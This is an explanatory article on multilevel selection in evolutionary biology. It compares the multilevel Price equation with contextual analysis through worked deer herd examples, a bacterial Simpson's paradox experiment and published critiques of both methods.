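# Price equation partitions and contextual analysis for detecting selection between levels

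## Selection among individuals, selection among groups, and how to tell them apart

Natural selection happens when individuals differ in some trait and those with more of it leave more offspring, or fewer, than the rest. Many animals also live in groups, some of which grow while others shrink or die out. Multilevel selection theory is the part of evolutionary biology that deals with both kinds of difference. Much of it concerns how to work out, when a trait spreads through a population made up of groups, how much of the spread comes from competition between groupmates and how much from differences between whole groups. The two main statistical methods for doing this, the multilevel Price equation and contextual analysis, often give different answers for the same population.

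Suppose wolves catch slow deer and miss fast ones. In one herd, nearly every deer is fast. In another, the deer run no faster than average, but most of them snort when they notice a wolf, and the whole herd bolts at the sound. Both herds outlast their neighbours. An observer who kept records only on herds would find that herds with a higher average speed or readiness to warn do better. Yet the herd a deer belongs to affects its survival only when the other deer give warnings. A fast deer would be just as safe in any other herd, and wolves would still catch a slow deer that joined the fast herd. A silent deer that joined the warning herd would be safer without having changed at all.

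An individual's trait, z, may be a measurement such as speed, or it may be 1 for a deer that warns and 0 for one that does not. Its fitness, w, is the number of offspring it leaves. The group trait, Z, is the mean z of the group's members, so a herd of ten with eight warners has Z = 0.8, and W is the group's mean fitness. Selection is the change in a population's make-up that results from an association between trait and fitness.

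Warning raises a further problem, because the deer that snorts draws attention to itself. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* notes that when only some vervet monkeys in a group give alarm calls, the silent ones have the advantage, other things being equal. Biologists call such behaviour altruism, without implying kind intentions, but they don't all define it the same way. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith (2002), in *Individualist and Multi-level Perspectives on Selection in Structured Populations*, compare two definitions. Both require that altruists do worse than non-altruists in every mixed group, but they differ on the benefit. Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson require that a group's total output rise with each altruist in it. Marcy Uyenoyama and Marcus Feldman require that an individual of either type do better the more altruists its group contains.

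Uyenoyama and Feldman's definition of altruism can classify a behavior differently from Sober and Wilson's. In a hypothetical population of paired deer, two silent deer leave two fawns each, two warners leave one each, and in a mixed pair the warner leaves none and the silent deer leaves three. Warning is altruism under Uyenoyama and Feldman's definition because either type leaves more fawns with a warner for a partner, but not under Sober and Wilson's because the pair's total falls from four to three to two as warners replace silent deer.

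Kerr and Godfrey-Smith also showed that one can describe any such case in two equivalent ways. A biologist can list the fitness of each type in each kind of group, treating the group as part of the individual's surroundings, or list each group's total output and the share that goes to each type. Either list can be calculated from the other, so biologists can agree on how many offspring each individual left and still disagree about the level at which selection acted.

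### Covariance and regression

Both methods rest on the same few statistical ideas, starting with covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. Suppose four deer run at 15, 16, 17 and 18 metres per second and leave 1, 0, 2 and 3 fawns, and that each fawn has only one parent, for simplicity. The covariance is found by multiplying each deer's difference from the mean speed (16.5) by its difference from the mean number of fawns (1.5), then averaging the four products. The slowest deer gives −1.5 × −0.5 = 0.75, the fastest gives 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, and the average of all four is 1.0. The covariance is positive because faster deer tend to leave more fawns. If speed made no difference, the products would tend to cancel out.

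A simple regression plots fawns against speed for the same data and fits the straight line that minimises the sum of squared vertical distances to the points. The slope of that line equals the covariance divided by the variance of the trait. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean speed, here 1.25, so the slope is 0.8 fawns for each extra metre per second. Covariance is therefore slope times variance, which in biological terms means that selection needs both variation in the trait and fitness that varies with the trait.

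Partial regression is useful when two traits are correlated. Suppose that six of eight long-legged deer are fast, but only two of eight short-legged ones are. Every fast deer leaves three fawns and every slow deer leaves one, regardless of leg length. The long-legged deer then average 2.5 fawns and the short-legged deer 1.5, so a simple regression of fawns on leg length would suggest that long legs add one fawn. But among deer of the same speed, leg length makes no difference. A regression that includes both traits makes this comparison, and gives a slope of 2 for speed and 0 for leg length. Each slope is a partial regression coefficient, the difference in fitness associated with a unit difference in one trait when the other is held fixed.

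### The Price equation for a single population

The American scientist George Price found a way to write the whole change in a trait's average, from one generation to the next, with a covariance in it. The derivation takes only a few lines. Let parent i have trait zᵢ and leave wᵢ offspring, and let δᵢ be the difference between the average trait of those offspring and the parent's own. The offspring of parent i then average zᵢ + δᵢ. To get the mean of the new generation, z̄′, weight each parent's figure by its number of offspring and divide by the mean number of offspring, w̄. Writing E for an average over all the parents,

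w̄z̄′ = E(w(z + δ)) = E(wz) + E(wδ).

Now subtract w̄z̄ from both sides. The left side becomes w̄ times the change in the mean, Δz̄. On the right, E(wz) − w̄z̄ is the covariance of w and z by definition, which leaves

w̄Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wδ).

The covariance is the selection term, the part of the change that arises because parents with different traits contributed different numbers of offspring. E(wδ) is the transmission term, the part that arises because offspring differ from their parents.

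If the fawns of the four deer all run as fast as their parents, the transmission term is zero and the mean speed rises by 1.0/1.5, or about 0.67 metres per second. As a check, the six fawns run at 15, 17, 17, 18, 18 and 18, which averages 17.17. If every fawn instead grows up to be one metre per second slower than its parent, perhaps because the pasture is poor, then E(wδ) is −1.5 and the mean speed falls by 0.33, even though selection favours speed as strongly as before.

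Despite its name, the transmission term includes everything outside the selection term, from mutation to a new source of food, as Frank (2012) stresses in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*. Frank also gives another version of the equation, in which the transmission term averages δ over all parents equally and the covariance pairs fitness with the offspring's trait instead of the parent's. Suppose that very sick animals leave no young, but would have had abnormal young if they had bred. The equal average counts this abnormality even though it never reaches the next generation, so the covariance has to cancel it. In the version above, these parents have w = 0 and drop out of the transmission term. The total change is the same in both versions, but the choice of how to divide it matters more once the population contains groups.

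The equation does not assume a straight-line relation between trait and fitness, although some readers have thought so because it contains a regression slope. *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner 2020) explains why. In the example, the line fits poorly, predicting 1.1 fawns for the deer that left none, yet slope times variance gives the effect of selection exactly. Luck is a bigger problem. If the fastest deer left three fawns only because the wolves happened to hunt elsewhere that spring, its good fortune still adds to the covariance. Gardner addresses this by defining w as the average number of offspring an individual would have across the ways things might have gone. That works well in theory, but a field biologist can observe only what happened that spring.

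Association also does not establish cause. Okasha (2004) points out in *Multi-Level Selection, Covariance and Contextual Analysis* that a positive covariance between a trait and fitness is evidence that the trait affects fitness, but that the trait may only be correlated with another trait that does, just as long legs were correlated with speed.

A more basic criticism is that the equation follows from definitions alone and so holds for any population. Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues have compared it to the footballer's advice that to win you must score more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs to know exactly that, and that the equation defines selection and, like any definition, makes no predictions. The critics are right that it forecasts very little. It gives the next generation's mean but not its covariance, so predicting change over many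 generations requires further assumptions, for instance about how groups form. But the equation can also be used to analyse a change that has already happened, which is most of what measuring selection in nature involves. Given the populations before and after, and a record of which descendants came from which ancestors, one can calculate fitnesses and divide up the change.

### Individuals or groups as the things counted

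"Group fitness" can mean two things. Pigliucci (2010), in *Okasha's evolution and the levels of selection*, credits John Damuth and Lorraine Heisler with separating them in 1988, under names that are now standard. In multilevel selection 1, or MLS1, a herd's fitness is the average number of fawns its members leave, and the aim is to explain why a trait such as warning becomes common among deer. In MLS2, a herd's fitness is the number of new herds it founds, and the aim is to explain why one kind of herd becomes common among herds. A herd that grows very large but never splits has high fitness by the first measure and zero by the second. Selection among species is the usual example of MLS2; David Jablonski suggested that some late Cretaceous molluscs became more common because of properties of the species, such as a wide geographic range. Biologists use the Price equation and contextual analysis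 mainly for MLS1, and W has that sense here.

### How the two methods arose

During the first half of the twentieth century, many biologists assumed with little argument that animals behave for the good of their group or species. George Williams's *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966) ended that, and for some years group selection was close to disreputable. Price left an engineering job at IBM at 44 and moved to the Galton Laboratory in London in 1967 (Frank 1995, *George Price's Contributions to Evolutionary Genetics*). Alan Robertson (1966) and C. C. Li (1967) had each published a covariance formula for selection before Price (1970) found it independently. Price recommended it as an aid to reasoning. He suggested that anyone with a theory of why deer shed their antlers each year should picture fitness plotted against the trait and ask whether the line would really slope.

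Price's own contribution was the exact equation with its transmission term, and in 1972 he showed that this term can itself be expanded. If the "parents" are groups, the change within each group has its own covariance, and the total change splits into selection between groups and selection within them. William Hamilton, the founder of kin selection theory, had thought group selection too vague to bother with. In a recollection quoted by ProSocial World (2022), Hamilton says Price asked him whether he had seen how the formula worked for group selection, and he had to say no. Hamilton's 1975 essay on human social behaviour used the expanded equation to treat selection at different levels, and many biologists came to read the equation's between-group part as the measure of group selection.

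That reading fails for the two herds. The fast herd does well only because it contains fast deer, but its success still adds to the between-group part. Heisler and Damuth (1987) proposed contextual analysis in response, in *A method for analyzing selection in hierarchically structured populations*. Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold had introduced partial regression in 1983 as a way to separate traits that affect fitness from traits that merely accompany them. Heisler and Damuth added group traits to the regression, which then estimates how a deer's own speed affects its number of fawns with its herd's mean speed held constant, and vice versa, as was done above for speed and leg length.

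The philosopher of biology Samir Okasha then compared the methods, and in the 2004 article judged contextual analysis preferable on balance. A companion paper, *Multilevel Selection and the Partitioning of Covariance* (Okasha 2004), compared three ways of dividing up the change and found none wholly satisfactory. In the book *Evolution and the Levels of Selection* (2006), Okasha went further and argued that no general formula can divide the change correctly among its causes in every MLS1 case. Reviewing the book, the philosopher Jonathan Kaplan wrote that moving from statistical patterns to causes generally takes detailed knowledge of the biological case, not a better formalism.

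The Price equation applies to any set of things with measurable traits, whether or not they have genes or are alive, provided there is a later set and a record of which came from which. Price's 1970 paper applied the covariance formula to students. If the chance of passing a course varies with IQ, and the course leaves IQ unchanged, the formula gives the difference in mean IQ between those who enter and those who finish. The two-level methods also require a record of who was grouped with whom. Developers now copy AI agents, alter them, drop the ones that perform badly and set the rest to work in teams, and the logs may record each of these steps. Applied to such logs, the same methods might show whether selection has begun to act on the teams as well as on the agents in them.

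## The multilevel Price equation, and traits that spread while declining in every group

The Price equation for a single population gives one covariance between trait and fitness, regardless of how the deer are grouped into herds. Applying the equation twice, once to the herds and once to the deer within each herd, splits that covariance into two parts.

Suppose every fawn has exactly its parent's trait, so that the transmission term for individual deer is zero. Now treat the herds as the parents. Herd k has trait Zₖ and mean fitness Wₖ, and its offspring are all the fawns its members leave. Those fawns need not average Zₖ, because some members leave more fawns than others. Write ΔZₖ for the difference. For herds, the equation then reads

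w̄Δz̄ = Cov(W, Z) + E(WΔZ).

The same equation, applied to the deer of herd k alone, gives WₖΔZₖ = Covₖ(w, z), where the subscript means that the covariance runs over the members of that herd only. Substituting this into the last term gives the multilevel Price equation:

w̄Δz̄ = Cov(W, Z) + E[Covₖ(w, z)].

The first term is positive when herds with more of the trait leave more fawns per member. The second is the covariance between trait and fitness among herdmates, averaged over herds. It comes from the herds' transmission term, so selection among the deer in a herd looks like imperfect inheritance at the herd level.

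Price worked downwards in this way, from groups to individuals, and assumed that groups never exchange members. Lehtonen, in *The Price equation and the unity of social evolution theory*, works upwards and doesn't need the assumption. Each deer's fitness is its herd's mean plus its departure from that mean, w = W + (w − W), so Cov(w, z) = Cov(W, z) + Cov(w − W, z). Herdmates all have the same W, so only their average trait, Z, affects the first term, and Cov(W, z) = Cov(W, Z). The departures w − W average zero in every herd, so the second term is the average of the within-herd covariances. Fawns count towards their parent's herd, wherever they go afterwards.

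When herds differ in size, averages over herds must weight each herd by its number of members, n. Otherwise a deer in a small herd counts for more than a deer in a large one. Covariances over all individuals, such as Cov(W, z), need no such weights because large herds already contribute more deer.

### A trait that declines in both herds and spreads

Population 1 consists of two herds of ten deer. Eight deer in herd A and two in herd B warn the rest of their herd about wolves. Each deer leaves w = 5 − z + 5Z fawns, where z is 1 for a warner and 0 for a silent deer, and Z is the fraction of warners in its herd. Each warner therefore loses one fawn by warning, but adds half a fawn to the total of every deer in its herd, including itself.

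| | Herd A | Herd B | Both herds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of warners before | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.500 |
| Fawns per warner | 8 | 5 | 7.4 |
| Fawns per silent deer | 9 | 6 | 6.6 |
| Fawns per deer | 8.2 | 5.8 | 7.0 |
| Warners among the fawns | 64 of 82 | 10 of 58 | 74 of 140 |
| Share of warners after | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.529 |

The share of warners falls in both herds but rises in the population. Herd A's mean fitness is 1.2 above the population mean and its Z is 0.3 above, while herd B is below by the same amounts. The two deviations multiply to 0.36 in each herd, so the between-group term, Cov(W, Z), is +0.36. Inside each herd, a warner leaves one fawn fewer than a silent deer and the variance of the trait is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the within-group term is −0.16. The terms sum to 0.20, and dividing by the mean fitness of 7 gives the rise of 0.029.

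If herd A had contained twenty deer, sixteen of them warners, the starting share of warners would have been 0.6. With each herd weighted by its size, the between-herd term is +0.32, the within-herd term is −0.16, and mean fitness is 7.4. The share therefore rises by 0.022, the same result as counting the 222 fawns directly. Leaving out the weights would still give 0.029.

Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. A trend that holds in every group can reverse when the groups are combined, if the groups differ in both make-up and outcome. *Cooperation in microbial communities and their biotechnological applications* retells a well-known case from the University of California, Berkeley, in the early 1970s. The graduate school accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, which looked like bias, but a comparison of departments showed that most of the women had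 applied to the most competitive ones. Among the deer, warners do worse than their silent herdmates in every herd, but eight of the ten warners live in the herd where all the deer do well, so warners average 7.4 fawns and silent deer average 6.6.

Many biologists identify altruism by opposite signs in the two terms. Wade (1985), in *Soft Selection, Hard Selection, Kin Selection, and Group Selection*, points out that other combinations matter too. A gene that makes an animal interfere with its neighbours may gain within groups and lose between them, the reverse of altruism. In livestock and crop breeding, the two terms usually have the same sign, and breeders can make faster progress by selecting at both levels at once than at either alone.

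Wade's version of the equation multiplies each within-group covariance by the group's mean fitness, which can mislead anyone comparing papers. The weight is correct there because Wade measures fitness within a group relative to that group's mean. In herd A, relative fitness is 8/8.2 for a warner and 9/8.2 for a silent deer, and its covariance with the trait is −0.0195, which is the change in the share of warners in that herd. Multiplying by 8.2 gives the absolute covariance, −0.16. But the equation above uses absolute numbers of fawns, so its covariance already includes the group's fitness. Adding the weight would count that fitness twice, making the within-group term −1.12, and the equation would wrongly show the trait declining.

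### Why the groups have to re-form

In Population 1 a herd's mean fitness is 5 + 4Z, so the between-group term is 4 times the variance among herd means (0.09). The within-group term is −1 times the average variance inside herds (0.16). Together these variances make up the whole population's variance of 0.25, and whether warning spreads depends on how that total is divided. If each herd had five warners, warning would decline because all the variance would be inside herds. Warning would spread much faster if all the warners were in one herd, since the variance would then be entirely between herds. For this total, warning spreads when the between-herd variance is above 0.05 and declines when it is below.

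Chance alone can produce that much variance if the groups are small. When a population that is half warners divides at random into groups of n, the variance among group means averages 0.25/n, which exceeds 0.05 only if n is below five. Lehtonen notes more generally that the between-group term can be nonzero even when group members are unrelated, particularly in small groups.

The variance between herds must persist for the trait to keep spreading. Suppose herds A and B exchange no members and can grow without limit, and the same rule for fitness holds in every generation.

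| Generation | Warners in A | Warners in B | Warners overall | Herd A's share of all deer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.500 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.529 | 59% |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.09 | 0.602 | 86% |
| 11 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.487 | 98% |

Warning spreads for five generations because herd A is outgrowing herd B. After that, nearly all the deer belong to herd A, so the steady decline in its share of warners becomes a decline across the whole population. Warners keep gaining only if the deer periodically mix and form new herds, some of which again get many more warners than others. If mixing left every herd with the same share of warners, the gain would end at once.

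### An experiment with two strains of bacteria

Chuang, Rivoire and Leibler (2009), in *Simpson's Paradox in a Synthetic Microbial System*, built a population of this kind from two strains of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. In both strains, a small signalling molecule switched on a gene for resistance to the antibiotic chloramphenicol. One strain, the producers, made the molecule all the time. The molecule passes freely through cell membranes, so the nonproducers in the same tube benefited without using resources to make it. The producers also made a fluorescent protein, so the researchers could count them.

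Before testing the mixtures, the researchers checked that the molecule was a shared benefit. In antibiotic, pure cultures of nonproducers grew more slowly than pure cultures of producers. The nonproducers grew better when the researchers added a synthetic version of the molecule, or liquid in which producers had grown.

Each of the main experiment's 21 trials used twelve cultures, ranging from no producers to all producers. The cultures grew first without the antibiotic and then for 12 to 13 hours with it. The share of producers did not rise in any mixture, and generally fell. But cultures that started with a larger share of producers grew to a larger final size (correlation 0.988). The researchers then pooled equal volumes of the ten mixed cultures. In the 19 trials where they measured the pool, the overall share of producers had risen by 0.105 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.011.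 This rise matched what they calculated from the separate cultures.

In that experiment the researchers chose the mixtures. To test whether chance could produce the variance instead, they diluted an even mixture so heavily that only a few cells landed in each of 288 small wells. When the average number of founding cells was low enough, the wells differed enough for the overall proportion of producers to rise. They then started from 10% producers and repeated the cycle of dilution, growth and pooling, with an average of two to three founders per well. After five rounds, producers made up more than 95% of the population.

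The result also depended on how long the cultures grew. If they grew until growth stopped on its own, those that began with 20% and 80% producers reached similar sizes. The covariance between composition and growth then disappeared, and so did the producers' gain.

The experiment shows that living cells can behave as the equation describes, and that founding small groups at random is enough to keep the process going. It is weaker evidence about nature, since the researchers engineered the strains and did all the mixing themselves. A later paper, *Strong segregation promotes self-destructive cooperation*, uses a theoretical model to show that strong separation into small groups can favour even cells that die for the benefit of others. To test this, the study used *E. coli* engineered to kill themselves when they meet an antibiotic and release an enzyme that breaks the drug down.

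### Traits that are not numbers

A deer either warns or does not, so we can code its behaviour as 1 or 0. Suppose instead that some deer snort, some stamp and the rest stay silent. We could number these behaviours 0, 1 and 2 and average them, but a different numbering could turn a rise in that average into a fall. Mann (2025), in *The Price Equation Since Price*, avoids this by following the whole distribution of types. Each individual gets a list with a 1 for its own type and a 0 for every other, so a snorter is (1, 0, 0) and a stamper is (0, 1, 0). Averaging these lists across a herd gives the proportion of each type.

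Let Pₖ be group k's share of the population before selection, P′ₖ its share afterwards, and Zₖ its list of proportions. With perfect inheritance, the two-level equation becomes

ΔZ = Σ Zₖ(P′ₖ − Pₖ) + Σ P′ₖΔZₖ,

where ΔZ on the left is the change in the proportions for the whole population. The first sum is selection between groups and the second is selection within them.

Suppose two herds start at equal size, one with proportions (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) of snorters, stampers and silent deer, the other with (0.1, 0.3, 0.6). The first herd grows to 60% of the population and its proportions shift to (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), while the second herd's proportions stay the same. Selection between herds then contributes (+0.04, 0, −0.04) and selection within them (−0.06, 0, +0.06). Overall, snorters fall from 30% to 28% and silent deer rise from 40% to 42%. The first herd's growth did not make up for the snorters'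 losses within it. The second sum again uses the group-fitness weight P′ₖ because ΔZₖ is a change in proportions.

Separate ordinary Price equations for each behaviour, scoring deer 1 if they show it and 0 if they don't, would give the same figures. Mann concedes that the new version differs only slightly from this, but it needs just one equation and makes explicit that each individual has exactly one type. It also works for numerical traits sorted into ranges, where it can detect selection that leaves the average unchanged, such as when the slowest and fastest deer both die young.

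Mann's framework gives each group exactly one descendant group, so it can't handle MLS2, in which a group's fitness is the number of new groups it produces. It also leaves out chance, inheritance from two parents, and the effects that individuals have on one another's fitness. It can include newcomers from outside the population, but they count under transmission because they had no share of the population on which selection could act.

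### What an identity can and cannot tell a biologist

The two-level equation, like the original, is true by definition. In *The Generalized Price Equation* (2024), van Veelen sharpens an earlier criticism of the original with the example of a population of two parents, one with a certain gene and two offspring, the other without the gene and with no offspring. The regression slope of fitness on the gene is 2, the variance is ¼ and mean fitness is 1, so the equation correctly gives a rise of ½ in the gene's frequency. But two animals are too few to show that the gene adds two offspring.

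The problem remains even though the two animals are the entire population. Van Veelen gives the example of a doctor who has records of every British child born over several years with some genetic disorder. These give a good estimate of a new patient's chances if one child in a thousand has the disorder, but a poor one if one in a million has it, although the records are complete in both cases. Similarly, the Price equation describes exactly what happened, but how the trait affects fitness has to be estimated statistically, and the estimate depends on the amount of data and the choice of model.

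*The general version of Hamilton's rule* (van Veelen, 2025) uses a simulation of two populations to show why the choice of regression model matters. Each population had 2,500 parents at each of eleven trait values, z, from 0 to 1. The expected number of offspring was 1 + z in one population and 1 + z² in the other. Fitting a straight line gave slopes of 0.982 and 0.984, and the Price equation balanced exactly in both populations. But the slope describes the trait's effect on offspring number only in the first population. In the second, a small increase in the trait makes almost no difference near z = 0 and a large one near z = 1. Adding a squared term to the regression recovered this pattern, and the Price equation still balanced. Every regression with a constant and a linear term for the trait yields such an equation, and all of these equations are identities, so balancing is no reason to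 prefer one of them.

On this view, a coefficient that changes with the make-up of the population is a sign of the wrong model. In Population 1, a regression of fawns on a deer's own trait, ignoring herds, has a slope of +0.8 (7.4 − 6.6). The slope correctly indicates that warning will spread, but it does not show that warning leaves a deer with one fewer fawn. If the herds stay apart, the slope turns negative after five generations, although the rule that determines fitness has not changed.

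Van Veelen uses this kind of case against a common reading of Hamilton's rule. Under the rule, altruism spreads when the benefit to the recipient, multiplied by the relatedness of the two individuals, exceeds the cost to the altruist. Biologists use it because it separates the cost from the benefit, not merely because it gets the direction of change right, which a regression on the individual's own trait also does. Sometimes two altruists together gain more, or less, than the sum of what each provides. Van Veelen argues that the rule then needs a further term, with its own benefit and its own measure of relatedness, and that the usual version misleads for the same reason as the simpler regression.

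The referees' reports published with *The general version of Hamilton's rule* largely accept its argument but question some of its presentation. One referee noted that the "generalized" equation, in its covariance form, applies only to cases that Price's original already covers. Van Veelen agreed, but kept the name because he had no better one. Another referee doubted that field biologists could estimate so many extra terms, since they rarely manage to measure even the three quantities in the usual rule. Van Veelen replied that they should at least stop testing whether Hamilton's rule holds. If regression defines the rule's costs and benefits, no data could contradict it, so the useful question is which version suits a given behaviour.

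The equation's defenders mostly accept, as Gardner does, that it makes no predictions. Lehtonen values such general models because they organise more specific ones and show how models that look different are related. *Foundations of ecological and evolutionary change* (2024) lists the breeder's equation and Hamilton's rule among the results that follow from the Price equation. Frank (2018), in *The Price equation program*, uses the equation to separate changes in the frequency of things from changes in their values, and finds the same separation in physics and information theory. LaGatta (2022), in *The Mathematics of Evolution*, also defends the abstract approach, but adds that it offers no biological insight without a model or data.

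The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. The figures of +0.36 and −0.16 for Population 1 correctly describe one generation, whatever rule produced the fawns. Van Veelen's criticism applies when someone interprets a slope as the effect of a trait, or expects it to stay the same in the next generation. The criticism therefore matters even more for contextual analysis, which begins with a regression and interprets its slopes.

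## How contextual analysis separates individual and group effects

In Population 1, deer in herd A leave 2.4 more fawns on average than deer in herd B. Any deer, warner or silent, leaves three more fawns in herd A because more of its herdmates warn. But herd A also has six more warners, each of which leaves one fewer fawn because it warns, and this lowers the herd's average by 0.6 relative to herd B. Contextual analysis separates the two effects by comparing deer that behave alike in different herds and deer that behave differently in the same herd.

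Social scientists face the same problem when they ask whether a pupil's exam results depend only on the pupil's own family income or also on that of the classmates. *Independence and the Levels of Selection* (Bourrat 2024) traces contextual analysis to the social sciences, where Boyd and Iversen described it in 1979. Heisler and Damuth brought it into biology to ask whether we need to know which group an individual belongs to in order to explain its fitness and, if so, which property of the group matters.

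In 1992, Goodnight, Schwartz and Stevens applied contextual analysis to theoretical populations whose fitness rules they had chosen. Goodnight (2005) summarises the results in *Multilevel selection*. The analysis detected no group selection when fitness depended only on an individual's own trait, and no individual selection when fitness depended only on the group's mean trait. In a model where every group left the same number of offspring, it detected selection at both levels, in opposite directions. Biologists still disagree about whether that last result is correct.

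### From the regression to the change in the trait

The analysis starts by giving each individual two traits, its own and its group's. A warner in herd A has z = 1 and Z = 0.8, and a silent deer in herd B has z = 0 and Z = 0.2. The herd's share of warners thus becomes a feature of each deer's circumstances, like the climate it lives in. The next step is to fit the regression

w = a + b1·z + b2·Z + e,

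where a is a constant and e is the residual, the part of an individual's fitness that the regression leaves unexplained. The slope b1 is the difference in fitness between individuals whose own traits differ by one unit but whose groups have the same mean. The slope b2, the contextual effect, is the difference between individuals with the same trait whose groups differ by one unit.

We can calculate both slopes for Population 1 by hand. A warner leaves one fawn fewer than a silent deer in the same herd, so b1 is −1. Both kinds of deer leave three more fawns in herd A, where Z is 0.6 higher, so b2 is 3/0.6 = 5. These slopes match the coefficients in the rule that generated the fawn counts, w = 5 − z + 5Z, and the residuals are all zero. Data from real animals would scatter around the fitted values.

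To find out what the slopes imply for the spread of warning, substitute the regression for w in the Price equation. As before, assume that fawns have exactly their parents' trait. Then

w̄Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) = b1·Var(z) + b2·Cov(Z, z) + Cov(e, z).

The last term is zero because a least-squares fit always leaves residuals that are uncorrelated with the traits in the regression. The middle term also simplifies. Departures from the herd's mean average zero in every herd, for traits as for fitness, so Cov(Z, z) equals Var(Z). The result is

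w̄Δz̄ = b1·Var(z) + b2·Var(Z).

In Population 1, Var(z) is 0.25 and Var(Z) is 0.09. The individual part is therefore −0.25 and the group part is +0.45. They sum to 0.20, the same total as before.

A biologist can also stop after estimating the regression slopes because, as Lehtonen points out, contextual analysis need not involve evolutionary change, whereas the Price equation always does. *The Group-Level Consequences of Sexual Conflict in Multigroup Populations*, a study of water striders, regressed each male's fitness on his own aggression and on the average aggression in his local pool. The study preferred contextual analysis to the Price equation because contextual analysis counts as group selection only what the pool's average explains beyond the male's own aggression.

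### Where the two partitions part ways

| Population 1 | Individual or within-group part | Group or between-group part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilevel Price equation | −0.16 | +0.36 | 0.20 |
| Contextual analysis | −0.25 | +0.45 | 0.20 |

The two rows differ by 0.09 in each part, and a little algebra shows why. Averaging the regression over the members of a herd gives W = a + (b1 + b2)Z, plus the herd's average residual, which is uncorrelated with Z. The between-group term of the Price equation is therefore

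Cov(W, Z) = (b1 + b2)·Var(Z),

or 4 × 0.09 = 0.36. What remains of the total is the within-group term, b1·(Var(z) − Var(Z)), or −1 × 0.16.

Both methods thus use the same two slopes. They differ only in how they classify b1·Var(Z), here −0.09, which comes from the fitness a deer loses by warning. Herd A has eight warners and herd B has two, so this loss reduces herd A's advantage. The Price partition classifies the term as between-group, as it does anything that changes the difference between herds. Contextual analysis classifies it as individual because a warner loses this fitness in any herd.

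Okasha describes the same contrast as one between simple and partial regression. A simple regression of fawns on Z, ignoring each deer's own behaviour, has a slope of 4, which measures how much more productive a herd becomes as its share of warners rises. The partial regression slope of 5 measures how much better the same kind of deer does in a herd with more warners.

Even that description needs qualifying, because a deer is part of its own herd and so gets back half a fawn from its own warning. Some biologists therefore replace Z with the mean for the other herd members, which changes both slopes.

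Lehtonen uses the two slopes to connect contextual analysis with Hamilton's rule. Dividing the equation for w̄Δz̄ by Var(z) gives b1 + b2·R, where R is Var(Z)/Var(z), the fraction of the variance that lies between groups. If b1 is minus the cost and b2 is the benefit, this is Hamilton's rule with R as relatedness. For Population 1 it gives −1 + 5 × 0.36 = 0.8, which is also the slope of fawns on a deer's own behaviour when herds are ignored. Goodnight adds that R need not reflect kinship, because shared culture or diseases that groupmates catch from one another can also make group members alike.

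Frank objects to Okasha's treatment of the two methods as rivals. Frank sees contextual analysis as a kind of path analysis, a regression technique that geneticists have long used to divide variation among possible causes. The Price equation does not specify what determines fitness, so replacing w with a regression is a natural extension. The derivation above supports Frank on this point, since it begins with Cov(w, z). But Frank's argument doesn't show which of the two rows in the table measures group selection. The multilevel Price equation and contextual analysis divide the same covariance differently, so a biologist reporting the strength of group selection in Population 1 still has to choose between 0.36 and 0.45.

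### Centring a trait on its group mean

It is easy to carry out the Price partition by accident while intending to do contextual analysis. Researchers often subtract a mean from a variable before fitting a regression. Subtracting the population mean from z and Z does no harm in the regression above, because it changes only the constant a. Subtracting each group's own mean from z has a very different effect. The same regression can be written as

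w = a + b1·(z − Z) + (b1 + b2)·Z + e.

The fitted values and residuals are the same as before, but the coefficient on Z is now b1 + b2, which in Population 1 is 4 instead of 5. Multiplying each coefficient by the variance of its variable, z − Z or Z, gives the Price partition of −0.16 and +0.36. Thies and Watson (2019) set out this equivalence in *Identifying causes of social evolution*.

The mistake matters most when b2 is zero, as it is for the deer's running speed. After centring, the coefficient on the herd's mean speed equals b1, and a significance test on it would appear to show group selection. Both versions of the model fit equally well, so measures of fit would not reveal the problem. A reader of a published study therefore needs to know whether the researchers centred the individual trait.

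Centring the trait makes sense if, for example, an animal benefits from being larger than its groupmates rather than from being large. Thies and Watson note that Heisler and Damuth discussed this choice of variables and gave examples where it might suit the biology. But it is a mistake to read the coefficient on Z as b2 after centring the trait.

In *Multilevel selection on individual and group social behaviour in the wild*, Philson, Martin and Blumstein (2025) standardised the individual traits of yellow-bellied marmots within each social group, and cautioned that the results depend on the scale at which traits are standardised. Standardising within a group subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so one unit can represent different amounts of behaviour in different groups. The algebra above does not carry over exactly, because the marmots' group traits were not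 simple averages of the individual ones. Still, standardising removes differences in average sociability between groups from the individual traits, and the group coefficients may pick up some of the effect of those differences.

### Group traits that are not averages

The group trait in the regression can be anything measurable about a group. Goodnight describes a field study of the jewelweed *Impatiens capensis* in which the group trait was density, measured by counting the plants within 25 centimetres of each individual. Philson and colleagues used the structure of marmot social networks. They paired the number of social partners a marmot had with the proportion of possible relationships in its group that existed, and made three similar pairs for other aspects of social life. A group's network has properties that no single marmot has, such as the number of relationships that would have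 to break before the group split in two.

For a group trait Y that is not the mean of z, the group part of the change becomes b2·Cov(Y, z). This covariance can be zero. For example, if crowded herds leave fewer fawns but warners are equally common in crowded and uncrowded herds, crowding lowers fitness without changing the share of warners. When Y is the mean of z, the covariance is positive whenever the groups differ in that mean.

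Choosing among possible group traits requires many groups. Population 1 has only two, so any property that differs between the herds, such as density or pasture quality, would fit the fawn data exactly as well as the share of warners does. With n groups, a regression can estimate separate slopes for at most n − 1 group traits, however many animals each group contains. The marmot study had 172 social groups.

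### Interactions between an individual and its group

So far, warning has reduced a deer's number of fawns by the same amount in every herd. Suppose instead that wolves give up when many deer snort at once, and that warners benefit most from this. In herd A, warners now leave 11 fawns and silent deer leave nine, while in herd B the numbers are still five and six. The regression without an interaction gives b1 = +0.5 and b2 = 7.5. The parts still add up to exactly the right total, 0.80, but b1 is the average of a gain of two fawns from warning in herd A and a loss of one in herd B, so it doesn't describe the effect of warning in either herd.

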